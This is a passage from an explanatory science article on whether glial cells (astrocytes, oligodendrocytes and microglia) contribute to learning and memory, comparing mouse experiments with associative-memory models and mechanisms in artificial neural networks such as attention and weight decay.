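Researchers could label the neurons and astrocytes that are active while a mouse learns, then activate the astrocytes while silencing the neurons. If the mouse still recalled the experience, the astrocytes would be doing more than driving the engram neurons. Dheeraj Roy of the University at Buffalo told Brzostowicki that this is now possible in principle, because engineered viruses can target astrocytes with 90 to 95% accuracy.

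Nagai wants researchers to confirm that the neurons are silent and the astrocytes active, and to watch the mice for longer than the usual 3 to 10 minutes. Nagai also wants tools that can silence astrocytes briefly, for example during sleep or just before recall, because the current method silences them permanently and so can't show when they matter.

Murphy-Royal doubts that the experiment would work, because engram neurons are the cells that make a mouse freeze. If those neurons were silent, activating astrocytes shouldn't produce freezing even if the astrocytes stored something, so a lack of freezing would be weak evidence that they store nothing. If the mouse did freeze, the freezing could still reflect general fear, so Murphy-Royal would check whether it happens only in response to a cue the mouse has learned to fear.

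Giving each mouse two equally rewarding memories would avoid the problem of general fear. One sound could signal sugar water on the left, and another sugar water on the right. Researchers would label the astrocytes active during trials with one of the sounds, then activate them later in silence. If the mouse went to the side that sound had signalled, it would show that those astrocytes can select a particular memory, though they might do so by exciting the neurons involved in it. To show that the astrocytes store part of the memory, researchers would have to alter them without changing the neurons or their synapses, and find that the mouse now went to the wrong side.

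## What do myelin-forming cells and microglia contribute to learning?

Oligodendrocytes and microglia, the other main kinds of glia, affect circuits differently from astrocytes. Oligodendrocytes change how fast signals travel between neurons, and microglia help determine which synapses neurons keep.

### How myelin changes the timing of signals

The myelin that oligodendrocytes wrap around an axon has short gaps called nodes of Ranvier, where the axon concentrates its sodium channels. A bare axon must regenerate an action potential along its whole length. Under myelin, less current leaks out and less charge is needed to change the voltage, so the signal runs quickly to the next node and the axon regenerates it only there. Scientific American puts the speedup at about 50 times. The speed also depends on the length and thickness of each sheath and the length of the nodes, according to *The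 Larval Zebrafish Vestibular System Is a Promising Model*. Oligodendrocytes can therefore change a signal's timing by adjusting myelin they have already made.

A signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel 10 millimetres at 1 metre per second, and 2 milliseconds at 5 metres per second. That difference can determine whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. In the usual form of spike-timing plasticity, a synapse strengthens if its input arrives a few milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if it arrives a few milliseconds after. Suppose a signal sets off 5 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires. At the slower speed it arrives 5 milliseconds after the neuron fires, so the synapse weakens, but at the faster speed it arrives 3 milliseconds before, so the synapse strengthens.

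Timing also matters when signals from several places must arrive together. *Remodelling of myelinated axons and oligodendrocyte differentiation is stimulated by environmental enrichment* cites research linking genetic myelin defects to signals that arrive out of step and to poor learning of forelimb movements. In *Developmental oligodendrocytes regulate brain function through the mediation of synchronized spontaneous activity*, researchers killed oligodendrocytes in newborn mice, and the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum remained less synchronised in adulthood.

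In adult brains, precursor cells keep dividing and maturing into oligodendrocytes, the cells that make myelin. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Progenitor Cells in the Brain Constantly Attempt to Produce New Myelin-Producing Brain* (2026) reports that these precursors start maturing at a constant pace, which doesn't increase in response to injury or age. Learning some tasks still seems to increase the number of new oligodendrocytes, perhaps by helping more of them survive.

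### Learning without new myelin

Ian McKenzie and colleagues (2014) tested whether mice need new oligodendrocytes to learn a skill. They deleted the gene Myrf from the precursors of these cells in adult mice. Precursors need Myrf to mature, so production of new oligodendrocytes fell to about a tenth of normal, while existing myelin stayed intact. The researchers then gave the mice a running wheel with irregularly spaced rungs, which normal mice take about a week to master.

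Mice without new oligodendrocytes spent as much time on the wheel as controls and improved with practice, but they stayed slower. A third of the 36 controls ran further in a week than the best of the 32 altered mice. Other mice that learned the wheel before losing the gene could still run at full speed three weeks later, so mice needed new oligodendrocytes to learn the skill but not to use it.

This result is harder to explain because myelin forms slowly. Xiao, Ohayon and colleagues, in *Rapid production of new oligodendrocytes is required in the earliest stages*, found that mice began producing more immature oligodendrocytes within 2.5 hours of starting on the wheel. But Pan, Mayoral and colleagues (2020), in *Preservation of a remote fear memory requires new myelin formation*, found almost no new mature oligodendrocytes in the prefrontal cortex after a week, though they found many after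 two to four weeks. If myelin forms as slowly in the circuits for running, any help in the first few days must come from something else, such as immature cells supplying axons with fuel.

A delay of weeks fits more easily with Pan and colleagues' main result, which concerns old memories. After they gave mice shocks in a chamber, precursors in the prefrontal cortex began dividing more. This did not happen in mice that only explored the chamber, or in mice that were shocked as soon as they entered and so didn't learn to fear it. A month later, the mice that had learned had more myelinated axons in the prefrontal cortex than mice left in their home cages.

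Mice that couldn't make new myelin froze as much as controls one day after the shocks, but less than controls after 30 days. The deficit also appeared when the researchers deleted Myrf after the one-day test, so the problem arose after the memory had formed normally. The mice froze normally again after new shocks, which rules out a general inability to freeze.

*Disruption of Oligodendrogenesis Impairs Memory Consolidation in Adult Mice* (Steadman, Xia and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in mice that learned the location of a hidden platform in a pool. Deleting Myrf straight after training had no effect on memory the next day, but 28 days later the mice searched the right area less than controls did. Deleting it 25 days after training did not impair memory. New oligodendrocytes therefore matter for a limited period after learning, while the brain is making the memory last.

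Steadman and colleagues also recorded brain rhythms during sleep. After fear learning, bursts of activity in the hippocampus called ripples normally became more closely coordinated with spindles, which are slower bursts in the prefrontal cortex. This didn't happen in mice whose oligodendrocyte precursors lacked Myrf. The researchers suggest that new myelin helps synchronise signals from the two regions. However, they made these recordings immediately after training, which left little time for myelin to form, so the result is better evidence that new oligodendrocytes affect coordination than that they do so by speeding up signals along axons.

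### When less new myelin helps

New myelin isn't always good for learning. *Forelimb Motor Learning and Memory Consolidation Drives Distinct Oligodendrocyte Plasticity* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports on mice trained to reach for food pellets. In the part of motor cortex that controls the trained paw, mice that learned the task made fewer new oligodendrocytes than mice that failed to learn it. The learners' nodes of Ranvier also grew longer. Production of new oligodendrocytes rose in the weeks after training.

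The 11 mice with Myrf deleted before training succeeded more often and made quicker movements than the 12 controls. Mice with Myrf deleted after training performed worse later. The table compares the four tasks.

| Task | New oligodendrocytes blocked before or during training | Blocked after training |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven running wheel | Slower learning | No loss of skill after three weeks |
| Hidden platform in a pool | Normal learning, but weaker memory the next day | Normal memory the next day, weaker after 28 days |
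| Fear of a chamber | Normal memory after one day, weaker after 30 | Weaker memory after 30 days |
| Reaching for a pellet | Better learning | Worse performance later |

The two motor tasks give opposite results in both columns. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to reach depends mainly on changes to existing myelin. Deleting Myrf lengthened the nodes even in untrained mice, so the deletion may have produced a change that normally comes from learning. This does not explain why the wheel task gives different results.

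### Does new myelin store anything?

New myelin would be suited to storing memories because some of it forms on particular axons and it lasts, since oligodendrocytes are very stable once formed. *Motor learning revamps the myelin landscape* (Xin and Chan, 2022) describes how Bacmeister and colleagues observed myelin in living mice as they learned to reach. Myelin changed on axons that learning had activated, and the changes correlated with how well the mice performed.

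Pan and colleagues conclude that activity during fear learning "instructs the formation of new myelin", which is a claim about what determines where myelin forms. For myelin to be instructive in learning, its position would also have to influence what the animal remembers. The deletion experiments can't test this because they block new oligodendrocytes throughout the brain. Pan and colleagues also gave mice clemastine, a drug that promotes myelin formation. The mice recalled the old fear better, but they also became afraid in other places. More myelin evidently strengthened the memory without making it more precise, although a drug that acts everywhere can't reproduce the effect of myelin placed on selected axons.

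New myelin may affect memory without changing the speed of signals. In *Myelin Maintenance and Addition Regulate Synaptic Plasticity in the Adult Mouse Cortex*, Pepper, Makowiecki and colleagues (2026) prevented adult mice from adding myelin and measured signals in the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons joining the two halves of the brain. The signals travelled at normal speed. But two months later, the dendrites near the cell bodies of motor cortex neurons had more thin, changeable spines and fewer large, stable ones than those in control mice. The proportions were similar to those at the start of the experiment, as if the synapses there had stopped maturing.

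New myelin helping synapses stabilise would explain why mice without it lose old memories and keep recent ones, and the memory would still be in the synapses. The speed measurement averaged over many axons, so it could have missed a change in a few, and the mice weren't learning a task. Myelin also seems to make circuits less changeable in younger animals. *Oligodendrocytes and myelin limit neuronal plasticity in visual cortex* reports that blocking new oligodendrocytes in adolescent mice left their visual cortex unusually easy to alter in adulthood.

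Side effects could also explain the deletion results. *Ablation of oligodendrogenesis in adult mice alters brain microstructure and activity* (2024) confirmed the deficit on the uneven wheel, but also found changes in brain structure and electrical activity in mice that had never used the wheel. *Inhibited oligodendrogenesis impairs attention and motivation in adult mice* reported modest problems with attention, and possibly motivation. Poor attention could slow learning on the wheel, but it can't easily explain why mice remember a shock normally after one day and poorly after 30 days.

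The best-supported conclusion is that new oligodendrocytes allow some kinds of lasting memory to form. To show that they also influence what is remembered, researchers would have to add or remove myelin on only one of several pathways and find that the animal remembers something different.

### How microglia remove and build synapses

Microglia constantly extend and withdraw fine branches that touch synapses. They can engulf and digest pieces of a synapse, and molecular tags influence which pieces they take. *Immunological synapse*, a 2025 review, describes C1q, part of an immune system called complement, as an "eat-me" signal and CD47 as a "don't-eat-me" signal. In brain tissue kept alive in a dish, researchers have seen microglia nibble at the sending side of a synapse without swallowing it whole. The details of how this pruning works are still controversial.

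Microglia also help build synapses. *Microglia Regulate Neuronal Circuits in Homeostatic and High-Fat Diet-Induced Inflammatory Conditions* describes experiments in young mice in which removing microglia reduced both the formation and the loss of dendritic spines, the sites of many synapses.

The review *Microglia* describes how Parkhurst and colleagues (2013) tested whether this matters for learning. After they killed the microglia in mice, learning caused less turnover of spines. The mice froze less in a test of fear memory and showed less interest in new objects, which suggests that they had trouble remembering the old ones. The researchers then left the microglia alive but removed their gene for BDNF, a protein that promotes the growth of synapses. Fewer spines formed and fear memory was impaired in the same way, but object memory was not. The loss of BDNF from microglia therefore explains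 some, but not all, of the effects of losing the cells.

### Microglia and forgetting

Chao Wang and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that studied reaching, asked whether microglia make mice forget. *The Role of Microglia in Perioperative Neuroinflammation and Neurocognitive Disorders* summarises the results. Mice that had been shocked in a chamber froze less there 35 days later than five days later. Over the same period, connections between engram cells declined, and microglia contained more synaptic proteins.

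The mice forgot less when the researchers removed their microglia or gave them minocycline, an antibiotic that makes microglia engulf less. Neither treatment isolates the effect of pruning, because minocycline has other effects and removing microglia stops everything they do. A third, more specific treatment used a virus to make brain cells produce CD55, which blocks complement, and these mice also froze more.

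According to *Neuronal Actin Remodeling and Its Role in Higher Nervous Activity*, microglia preferentially removed synaptic material from engram cells that had become less active. If so, pruning affects which memories survive, but the neurons' activity determines which synapses the microglia remove.

Microglia may also be involved in forgetting early childhood. Mice, like people, lose most memories from infancy. *Microglial activity during postnatal development is required for infantile amnesia in mice* reports that young mice kept these memories when the drug minocycline reduced microglial activity. The researchers consider pruning a plausible cause of the forgetting, but microglia also remodel the material between cells, which could affect memory too.

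### Mice that learn without microglia

Removing most of a mouse's microglia often does no obvious harm to learning, which suggests the cells aren't essential for it. Researchers can do this by feeding mice PLX5622, a drug that blocks a receptor microglia need to survive. In *Colony-stimulating factor 1 receptor inhibition prevents microglial plaque association and improves cognition*, mice treated for two weeks learned to find an escape hole as fast as controls and remembered it a day later, with 10 mice in each group. In *Elimination of microglia improves cognitive function following cranial irradiation*, healthy mice lost about 90% of their microglia for six weeks and performed normally on tests of object memory and fear.

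These results conflict with Parkhurst's, even though some of the tests were of the same kind. Other experiments fall in between. *Microglial depletion rescues spatial memory impairment caused by LPS administration* found that three to four weeks without microglia slightly impaired spatial memory. *Roles of Microglia in Synaptogenesis, Synaptic Pruning, and Synaptic Plasticity* cites a study in which PLX5622 caused learning deficits that disappeared when the microglia returned. Differences in how the microglia were removed, how long they were absent and how old the animals were could all contribute, but none clearly explains all the results.

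The results on forgetting are easier to reconcile. A test one day after training can't detect a process that takes weeks, so mice without microglia could learn normally and still forget more slowly.

Mice that lack microglia from birth also learn mostly normally, according to *Microglia regulate central nervous system myelin growth and integrity*. They made as many new oligodendrocytes during training as normal mice, but did not show the usual increase in myelinated axons six weeks later. Microglia may therefore help new oligodendrocytes form lasting myelin after learning. But the number of myelinated axons in a mouse didn't predict how well it adapted when the task changed.

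### Delays and pruning in artificial networks

Signals in a standard artificial network have no travel time, because each layer simply waits for the one before it. Some networks give each connection a delay $d_i$ as well as a weight:

$$y(t) = f\left(\sum_i w_i\, x_i(t-d_i) + b\right)$$

Suppose a unit responds only when two pulses arrive together, and its connections have delays of 10 and 2 milliseconds. If the first input fires at 0 milliseconds and the second at 8, both pulses arrive at 10 and the unit responds. If the second fires at 0 and the first at 8, the pulses arrive 16 milliseconds apart and it doesn't. The delays let the unit detect the order of its inputs, and gradient descent can learn them along with the weights.

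Learned delays affect timing as myelin does, but they can be set much more precisely because gradient descent can adjust each one separately to reduce an error. An oligodendrocyte, whereas, wraps dozens of axons, and extra myelin on the main trunk of an axon changes the arrival time at every synapse beyond it. None of the mouse experiments shows that oligodendrocytes receive anything like an error signal for each axon. Learned delays also have no equivalent of feeding an axon or stabilising a synapse. Transformers don't need delays to compare earlier and later words, because attention gives them direct access to earlier tokens.

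Engineers also prune artificial neural networks, but usually to make them smaller and reduce the computation they need. They delete weights from a trained network, often those closest to zero, then train it further to recover any lost accuracy. The aim is to keep what the network has learned, whereas pruning by microglia seems to make mice forget. Many pruning methods also only remove connections, while microglia help form new ones.

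Weight decay is a closer counterpart of forgetting. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. If the fraction is 0.1%, a weight that training doesn't reinforce halves in about 700 steps. Connections that no longer contribute tend to disappear, as do the synapses of inactive engram cells. But weight decay applies the same rule to every weight, without chemical tags or any measure of how active a unit is. It also stops when training stops, so a finished network doesn't gradually forget during use.

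## What could a network with astrocytes compute that neurons alone could not?

Experiments have not settled whether astrocytes store any part of a memory, but theorists have written equations for networks of neurons and astrocytes to work out what they could do. In the model in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2025), one astrocyte could in theory help a thousand neurons store millions of memories.

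A model like this can show that astrocytes could do something useful, but experiments are needed to show that they do. Showing that neurons alone could not do it also requires comparing the model with the best neuron-only networks.

### Hopfield's memory

An associative memory recovers a whole pattern from part of it, as a few notes can bring back a song. In 1982 John Hopfield described a simple network that does this. Each neuron has an activity between −1 (silent) and 1 (firing fast), and a memory is a pattern of 1s and −1s, one for each neuron. To store a memory, the network adds 1 to the strength of the connection between two neurons if their values in the memory match and subtracts 1 if they differ.

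Suppose four neurons store memory A, (1, 1, −1, −1), and memory B, (1, −1, 1, −1). The first and fourth neurons have opposite values in both memories, so their connection has a weight of −2. The fourth neuron's connections to the second and third have a weight of zero, because the two memories cancel out. If the first three neurons are set as in A and the fourth starts at 0, the fourth neuron's input is $-2 \times 1 = -2$. This is negative, so the neuron moves to −1, which completes A.

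The same answer comes from measuring how well the current state matches each memory. The overlap $m_\mu$ with memory $\mu$ is the sum, over all neurons, of the neuron's activity $\phi_i$ times its value $\xi_i^\mu$ in that memory:

$$m_\mu = \sum_i \xi_i^\mu \phi_i, \qquad \text{input to neuron } i = \sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu m_\mu$$

In the example, the overlap is 3 with A and −1 with B. The fourth neuron's input is $(-1)(3) + (-1)(-1) = -2$, as before. Each memory pushes every neuron toward that neuron's value in the memory, with a strength equal to the overlap.

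These pushes lower a quantity called the energy, $E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\mu m_\mu^2$. The network behaves like a ball rolling downhill, with a memory at the bottom of each valley. If it stores too many memories, neighbouring valleys merge and the ball comes to rest somewhere that matches none of them. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) gives the limit as about $0.14N$ random memories for $N$ neurons, or 140 memories for 1,000 neurons.

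### Why a higher power stores more

Krotov and Hopfield raised this limit by replacing the square in the energy with a higher power. Suppose the network's state has an overlap of 10 with the right memory and 5 with a similar one. Squaring these gives 100 and 25, a ratio of 4 to 1, while raising them to the fourth power gives 10,000 and 625, a ratio of 16 to 1. Similar memories therefore interfere less, and the valleys become narrow enough for many more to fit.

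For perfect recall of random memories, the limits are roughly:

$$K_{\text{square}} \approx \frac{N}{2\ln N}, \qquad K_{\text{fourth power}} \approx \frac{N^3}{30\ln N}$$

With 100 neurons, these give 11 memories and 7,200. With 1,000 neurons, they give 72 and 4.8 million. (The figure of 140 is higher than 72 because it allows a few neurons to end up wrong.)

Such a network is hard to build from brain cells. Multiplying out a fourth power gives terms that combine the activities of four neurons, but an ordinary synapse joins only two. Synapses also have too little storage space, as Krotov and Hopfield (2020) explain in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*. A group of $N$ neurons has at most $N^2$ synapses, each holding a few bits. A memory takes about $N$ bits, so the synapses have room for only about $N$ memories. A network that stores $N^3$ memories must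 keep most of the information elsewhere.

### Adding an astrocyte

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov propose that the rest of the information is inside an astrocyte. In their model, every synapse has its own astrocyte process, one of the cell's fine branches. Three equations describe how the neurons, synapses and processes change:

$$\tau_n \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j g_{ij}\phi_j$$

$$\tau_s \frac{ds_{ij}}{dt} = -\alpha s_{ij} + \phi_i\phi_j + \psi_{ij}$$

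$$\tau_p \frac{dp_{ij}}{dt} = -\gamma p_{ij} + \sum_{k,l} T_{ijkl}\,\psi_{kl} + g_{ij}$$

The left side of each equation is a rate of change, and the constants $\tau$ set how fast each part responds. In the first equation, the voltage $x_i$ of neuron $i$ rises or falls with its inputs and determines its activity $\phi_i$. Each input is another neuron's activity times the strength $g_{ij}$ of the synapse between them.

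The second equation describes the state $s_{ij}$ of that synapse, which determines its strength. The state depends on the joint activity of the two neurons, as in Hebbian learning, and on a signal $\psi_{ij}$ from the astrocyte. In the third equation, the calcium level $p_{ij}$ in the process determines that signal. The process responds to its own synapse and to calcium signals from other processes. The number $T_{ijkl}$ sets how strongly the process at synapse $kl$ affects the one at synapse $ij$.

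When the network has settled on a memory, nothing is changing, so the left sides are all zero. The derivation also sets the leaks $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to zero for simplicity. The second equation then becomes $0 = \phi_i\phi_j + \psi_{ij}$, so $\psi_{ij} = -\phi_i\phi_j$. Putting this into the third equation gives the strength of the synapse:

$$g_{ij} = \sum_{k,l} T_{ijkl}\,\phi_k\phi_l$$

The strength of the synapse between neurons $i$ and $j$ now depends on what neurons $k$ and $l$ are doing, even if they are far away. Putting this into the first equation leaves only neurons:

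$$x_i = \sum_{j,k,l} T_{ijkl}\,\phi_j\phi_k\phi_l$$

Neuron $i$ responds to three other neurons multiplied together, which is the four-neuron interaction that an ordinary synapse can't provide.

To store memories, the model sets each $T_{ijkl}$ to the sum, over all memories, of $\xi_i\xi_j\xi_k\xi_l$. The synaptic strength then simplifies to:

$$g_{ij} = \sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu\, m_\mu^2$$

This is Hopfield's rule, except that each memory's contribution is also multiplied by the square of its current overlap. If the right memory has an overlap of 10 and a similar one has an overlap of 5, the astrocyte multiplies their contributions by 100 and 25. Each memory then pushes on each neuron in proportion to $m_\mu^3$, so the right memory pushes 8 times as hard as the similar one, compared with twice as hard in Hopfield's network. The energy contains $m_\mu^4$, so the capacity grows as $N^3$.

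### Is the astrocyte network more efficient?

Neurons alone can carry out the same calculation. In Krotov and Hopfield's 2020 network, ordinary synapses connect the original neurons to a second group of hidden neurons, one for each memory. Each hidden neuron receives the overlap with its memory, cubes it, and sends the result back. Storing 4.8 million memories this way takes 4.8 million hidden neurons, so the argument for astrocytes is about efficiency.

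Kozachkov and colleagues measure efficiency as memories per computing unit. Their network has $N$ neurons, $N^2$ synapses and $N^2$ astrocyte processes, so about $N^2$ units store about $N^3$ memories, or about $N$ per unit. The hidden-neuron network stores at most one memory per unit, however large it gets. The comparison counts synapses as units only in the astrocyte network, which lowers that network's figure.

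The advantage disappears if the count is of adjustable connections instead. The table ignores constant factors and slowly changing logarithms.

| Network | Memories | Units | Adjustable connections | Bits stored per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield | $N$ | $N$ neurons | $N^2$ synapses | Constant |
| Hidden neurons | $K$ | $N + K$ neurons | $NK$ synapses | Constant |
| Neurons and one astrocyte | $N^3$ | $N^2$ neurons, synapses and processes | $N^4$ calcium flows | Constant |

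None of the networks stores more per connection as it grows. The astrocyte network gains its factor of $N$ because each process has an enormous number of connections but counts as one unit. This would save material and energy only if calcium flows inside a cell take much less to build and run than neurons do, and if the astrocyte can set those flows separately.

### Could a real astrocyte do this?

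An astrocyte can contact more than a million synapses, about enough to have one process for every pair among 1,000 neurons. The model's storage rule gives each of these million processes a separate adjustable link to every other, a trillion links in all. But calcium spreading inside the cell would mostly affect nearby processes, and nobody has shown that an astrocyte can adjust the calcium flow between one particular pair of processes.

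Kozachkov and colleagues estimate that storing $K$ memories in a network of $N$ neurons takes at least $K/N$ links per process. For 1,000 neurons to store 4.8 million memories, each process would need about 4,800 links. If each process had only 10, the limit would be about 10,000 memories, and it would grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, as in Hopfield's network. The limit may be even lower in real brains, because most of the thinnest astrocyte branches surround synapses in clusters.

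The astrocyte would also have to learn the right flows. Under the storage rule, the flow between two processes changes according to the activity of four neurons, two at each synapse. This rule extends Hebbian learning, but no experiment has found it in astrocytes.

The proof that the network always settles requires several symmetries, which Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023) list in an earlier version, *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*. Calcium must flow equally easily in both directions between two astrocyte processes, which is plausible for diffusion. But synapses between two neurons must also be equally strong in both directions, which is rarely true in brains.

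To see whether the network could work without these symmetries, the team used gradient descent to train a version to fill in pictures with about 40% of their pixels covered. It succeeded, but it was much simpler than the network in the theory. With 12,288 neurons, the full model would have about 23 quadrillion calcium flows. The trained version had one process for each sending neuron, which cut the number to about 150 million.

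A separate simulation used the full storage rule and correctly recalled images after storing 25 of them as patterns of 768 values. By the $0.14N$ rule, Hopfield's network could store about 107 random patterns of that size. The simulation confirms that the equations work but doesn't test the extra capacity.

No biological experiment has directly tested whether astrocytes store memories, either. Kozachkov and colleagues predict that stopping calcium from spreading inside astrocytes would badly impair recall. However, this could also disrupt astrocytes' signals to synapses, so recall could fail even if astrocytes stored nothing. It would be much stronger evidence if changing particular calcium flows made an animal recall something different.

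Maurizio de Pittà, a researcher in Toronto not involved in the work, told Live Science (*Star-shaped brain cells may underpin the brain's massive memory storage*) that the model offers a "biologically grounded explanation". But he added that there is still no clear proof that these calcium interactions help create, store or recall memories.

### Large memories without astrocytes

*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) describes a neuron-only network that doesn't need one hidden neuron per memory. Several hidden neurons can be active at once, and each memory is a combination of them. If each of the $N_h$ hidden neurons is either on or off, they have $2^{N_h}$ combinations. All of these can be stable if the visible neurons, which hold the pattern itself, greatly outnumber the hidden ones. A network with 20 hidden neurons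 and 2,000 visible ones can therefore have about a million stable states.

The researchers trained a network with 50 hidden and 784 visible neurons on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It formed 57,913 distinct stable states for them. A larger network, with 500 hidden neurons, formed 49,982 states for 50,000 colour photographs. It used only ordinary connections between pairs of neurons, although gradient descent had set their strengths.

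These numbers can't be compared directly with the astrocyte network's capacity, which is for random patterns. The digit network has only 39,200 connections, far too few to record 60,000 unrelated images. It can store the digits because they share strokes and curves, which the hidden neurons can reuse. The recalled images are recognisable but not exact. Real experiences also share many parts, so the digit test may be a better guide to what a brain needs than a test with random patterns. Either way, a large memory capacity isn't evidence that a brain must use astrocytes.

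### Attention from neurons and astrocytes

Raising the overlap to a power is one way to favour the best match, and taking its exponential is another. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) proves that an exponential function gives a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For overlaps of 10 and 5, the ratio of the exponentials is about 148 to 1.

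Attention in a transformer uses the same function to set its weights. Each token has a key, which describes what it offers, and a value, which holds the information it can pass on. The token that is collecting information has a query, which describes what it needs. The weight on token $i$ is:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{k_i \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{k_j \cdot q}}$$

The match $k_i \cdot q$ between a key and the query is an overlap like those above. If three tokens have matches of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the three tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

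The division is hard to explain biologically because it requires a total over every token, including those that arrived earlier. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, give this job to an astrocyte. Their network works in two phases:

1. In the writing phase, tokens arrive one at a time. Hebbian learning links each token's key, as a pattern of activity in a hidden layer of neurons, to its value in an output layer. Meanwhile, the connections from the hidden neurons to the astrocyte strengthen with each neuron's activity, which keeps a running total of the keys.
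2. In the reading phase, a query activates the hidden neurons. The synapses produce the sum of the values, each multiplied by its exponential. The astrocyte's calcium spreads evenly through its processes and settles at a level proportional to the total of the exponentials, 11.11 in the example. The astrocyte then weakens all the synapses by that factor, which completes the division.

The hidden neurons' response must be chosen so that comparing two patterns gives roughly the exponential of their match. In simulations, the network's output was very close to a real transformer's once the hidden layer had 5 to 10 times as many neurons as there are numbers in a token's list. The team also copied weights from a trained language model, and the astrocyte's response closely followed the totals the model computed. The copied weights came from ordinary training, so this test doesn't show that neurons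 and astrocytes could learn them.

This job is less demanding for an astrocyte than storing millions of memories, because calcium only has to average out across the cell. The main problem is speed. Calcium waves travel a few tens of micrometres per second, and neighbouring astrocytes are a few tens of micrometres apart, so averaging across one cell could take about a second, in which time people speak two or three words. Some astrocyte processes respond within a few hundred milliseconds, but for speech, the writing phase would require connections from neurons to astrocytes to change in less than a second, and nobody has observed this.

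The 2023 paper also describes a version without astrocytes, in which a single inhibitory neuron computes the total and divides the signals by it. Neuroscientists disagree about whether inhibition can divide signals in this way, so the astrocyte version may be more plausible. Still, if brains do compute attention, they might do it without astrocytes.

The model suggests how a brain might do something that artificial networks already do. Computers can easily add up a total and divide by it, and transformers used attention years before this model appeared. The model therefore gives no reason to think that artificial networks lack anything.

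### Attention that emerges from competition

The 2023 network computes attention because its designers arranged every step to match the formula. Vivet and Arenas (2026), in *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics*, start with Hopfield's network and let the memories compete. Each memory has a gain, a number that multiplies its contribution to the synapses. The gains always add up to 1, so one memory can gain influence only if others lose it. A memory's gain grows when it matches the current state better than average, and the gains eventually settle at:

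$$p_\mu = \frac{e^{f_\mu/\theta}}{\sum_\nu e^{f_\nu/\theta}}, \qquad f_\mu = \frac{m_\mu^2}{2N}$$

This has the same form as the attention weights. The temperature $\theta$ determines how strongly the network favours the best match. With 30 neurons and overlaps of 10 and 5, the ratio of the gains is about 3.5 to 1 when $\theta$ is 1 and about 270,000 to 1 when $\theta$ is 0.1.

Vivet and Arenas compared their model with Hopfield's and with the 2025 astrocyte model, using 20 neurons and between 2 and 200 random memories. Their model made the fewest errors on average, especially with many memories. But the networks were tiny, and all three had the same limited time to settle, which could put a slower model at a disadvantage.

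The slowness of astrocytes is a problem here too. When the simulated neurons changed much faster than the gains, the network often settled on a wrong memory, which the gains then reinforced. Real neurons are usually much faster than astrocytes, so the brain may be closer to this case than to the main simulations, in which neurons and gains had the same speed.

The physical basis of a gain is also unclear. In Hopfield's network, every memory uses every synapse, so an astrocyte that strengthened one synapse would affect all the memories. Vivet and Arenas acknowledge that the gain combines many biological processes into one number, and leave open which processes could produce it.

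*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) uses the comparison more loosely. It adds a circuit that uses context to favour some memories before recall begins, and calls it the counterpart of astrocytes. The comparison is based only on the circuit's function, so the model doesn't depend on whether astrocytes do the same.

### Keeping count of failures

Slowness could help a network add up evidence over time, as astrocytes seem to do in zebrafish that give up swimming. Vedovati, Monosov and colleagues (2026) explore this in *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation*. Their model has a fast network, representing neurons, and a slow one, representing astrocytes. On each trial, the fast network receives a point on a circle, stores it for a short time, and then has to reach for a target. One of four hidden rules determines the correct target. Each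 rule stays in force for 3 to 25 trials before the next is drawn at random.

The slow network changes only between trials. It receives the last choice of rule and whether a reward followed, then picks a rule for the next trial by adjusting the fast network's connections. Rewards are unreliable, so a missing reward could be due to a rule change or just bad luck.

In the easiest version, the right rule earns a reward 90% of the time and each wrong rule about 3%. A missing reward is then 9.7 times as likely under a wrong rule as under the right one. In the hardest version, the figures are 48% and 17% and the ratio is only 1.6, so about five missing rewards in a row provide as much evidence as one does in the easiest version.

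The trained networks behaved accordingly. When rewards were less reliable, they waited through more failures before switching rules. After a reward, the slow network's activity stayed in a region that corresponded to the current rule. Each failure moved the activity toward the border of another region, and crossing that border switched the network to a different rule. In the harder versions, each failure moved the activity a shorter distance.

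This works even when each slow unit connects only to its neighbours, as astrocytes do, so it is much easier to reconcile with biology than a trillion separate calcium flows. It also fits the zebrafish experiments, although the fish only stop swimming, whereas the model goes on to select a new rule.

Vedovati and colleagues also trained a single network of the same size, without separate fast and slow parts, and it had difficulty learning the task. They point out that it could in principle have done everything the two-part network did, so the advantage of the two-part network was that it was easier to train. Some of that advantage may have come from the training method, because the fast part was trained on the correct answers, while the single network was trained only on rewards. The slow part consists of ordinary artificial units that update less often, and a group of slowly changing neurons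 could play the same role.

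## Do artificial networks learn better when these features are added?

Published comparisons of networks with and without a brain-like feature are often poorly controlled. The network with the feature may also have a different layout or better tuning, and the one without it may be weaker than the best available method. Researchers can narrow down the cause of a gain with an ablation, in which they remove one part of the system at a time and measure how performance changes.

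### Networks that control their own plasticity

The weights of a standard network stay fixed once training ends. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, built networks whose connections keep changing during use, and trained the networks to control those changes. Each connection has a fixed part, $w_{ij}$, and a plastic part, $H_{ij}$:

$$\text{strength}_{ij}(t) = w_{ij} + \alpha_{ij} H_{ij}(t)$$

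$$H_{ij}(t+1) = H_{ij}(t) + M(t)\,x_i(t-1)\,x_j(t)$$

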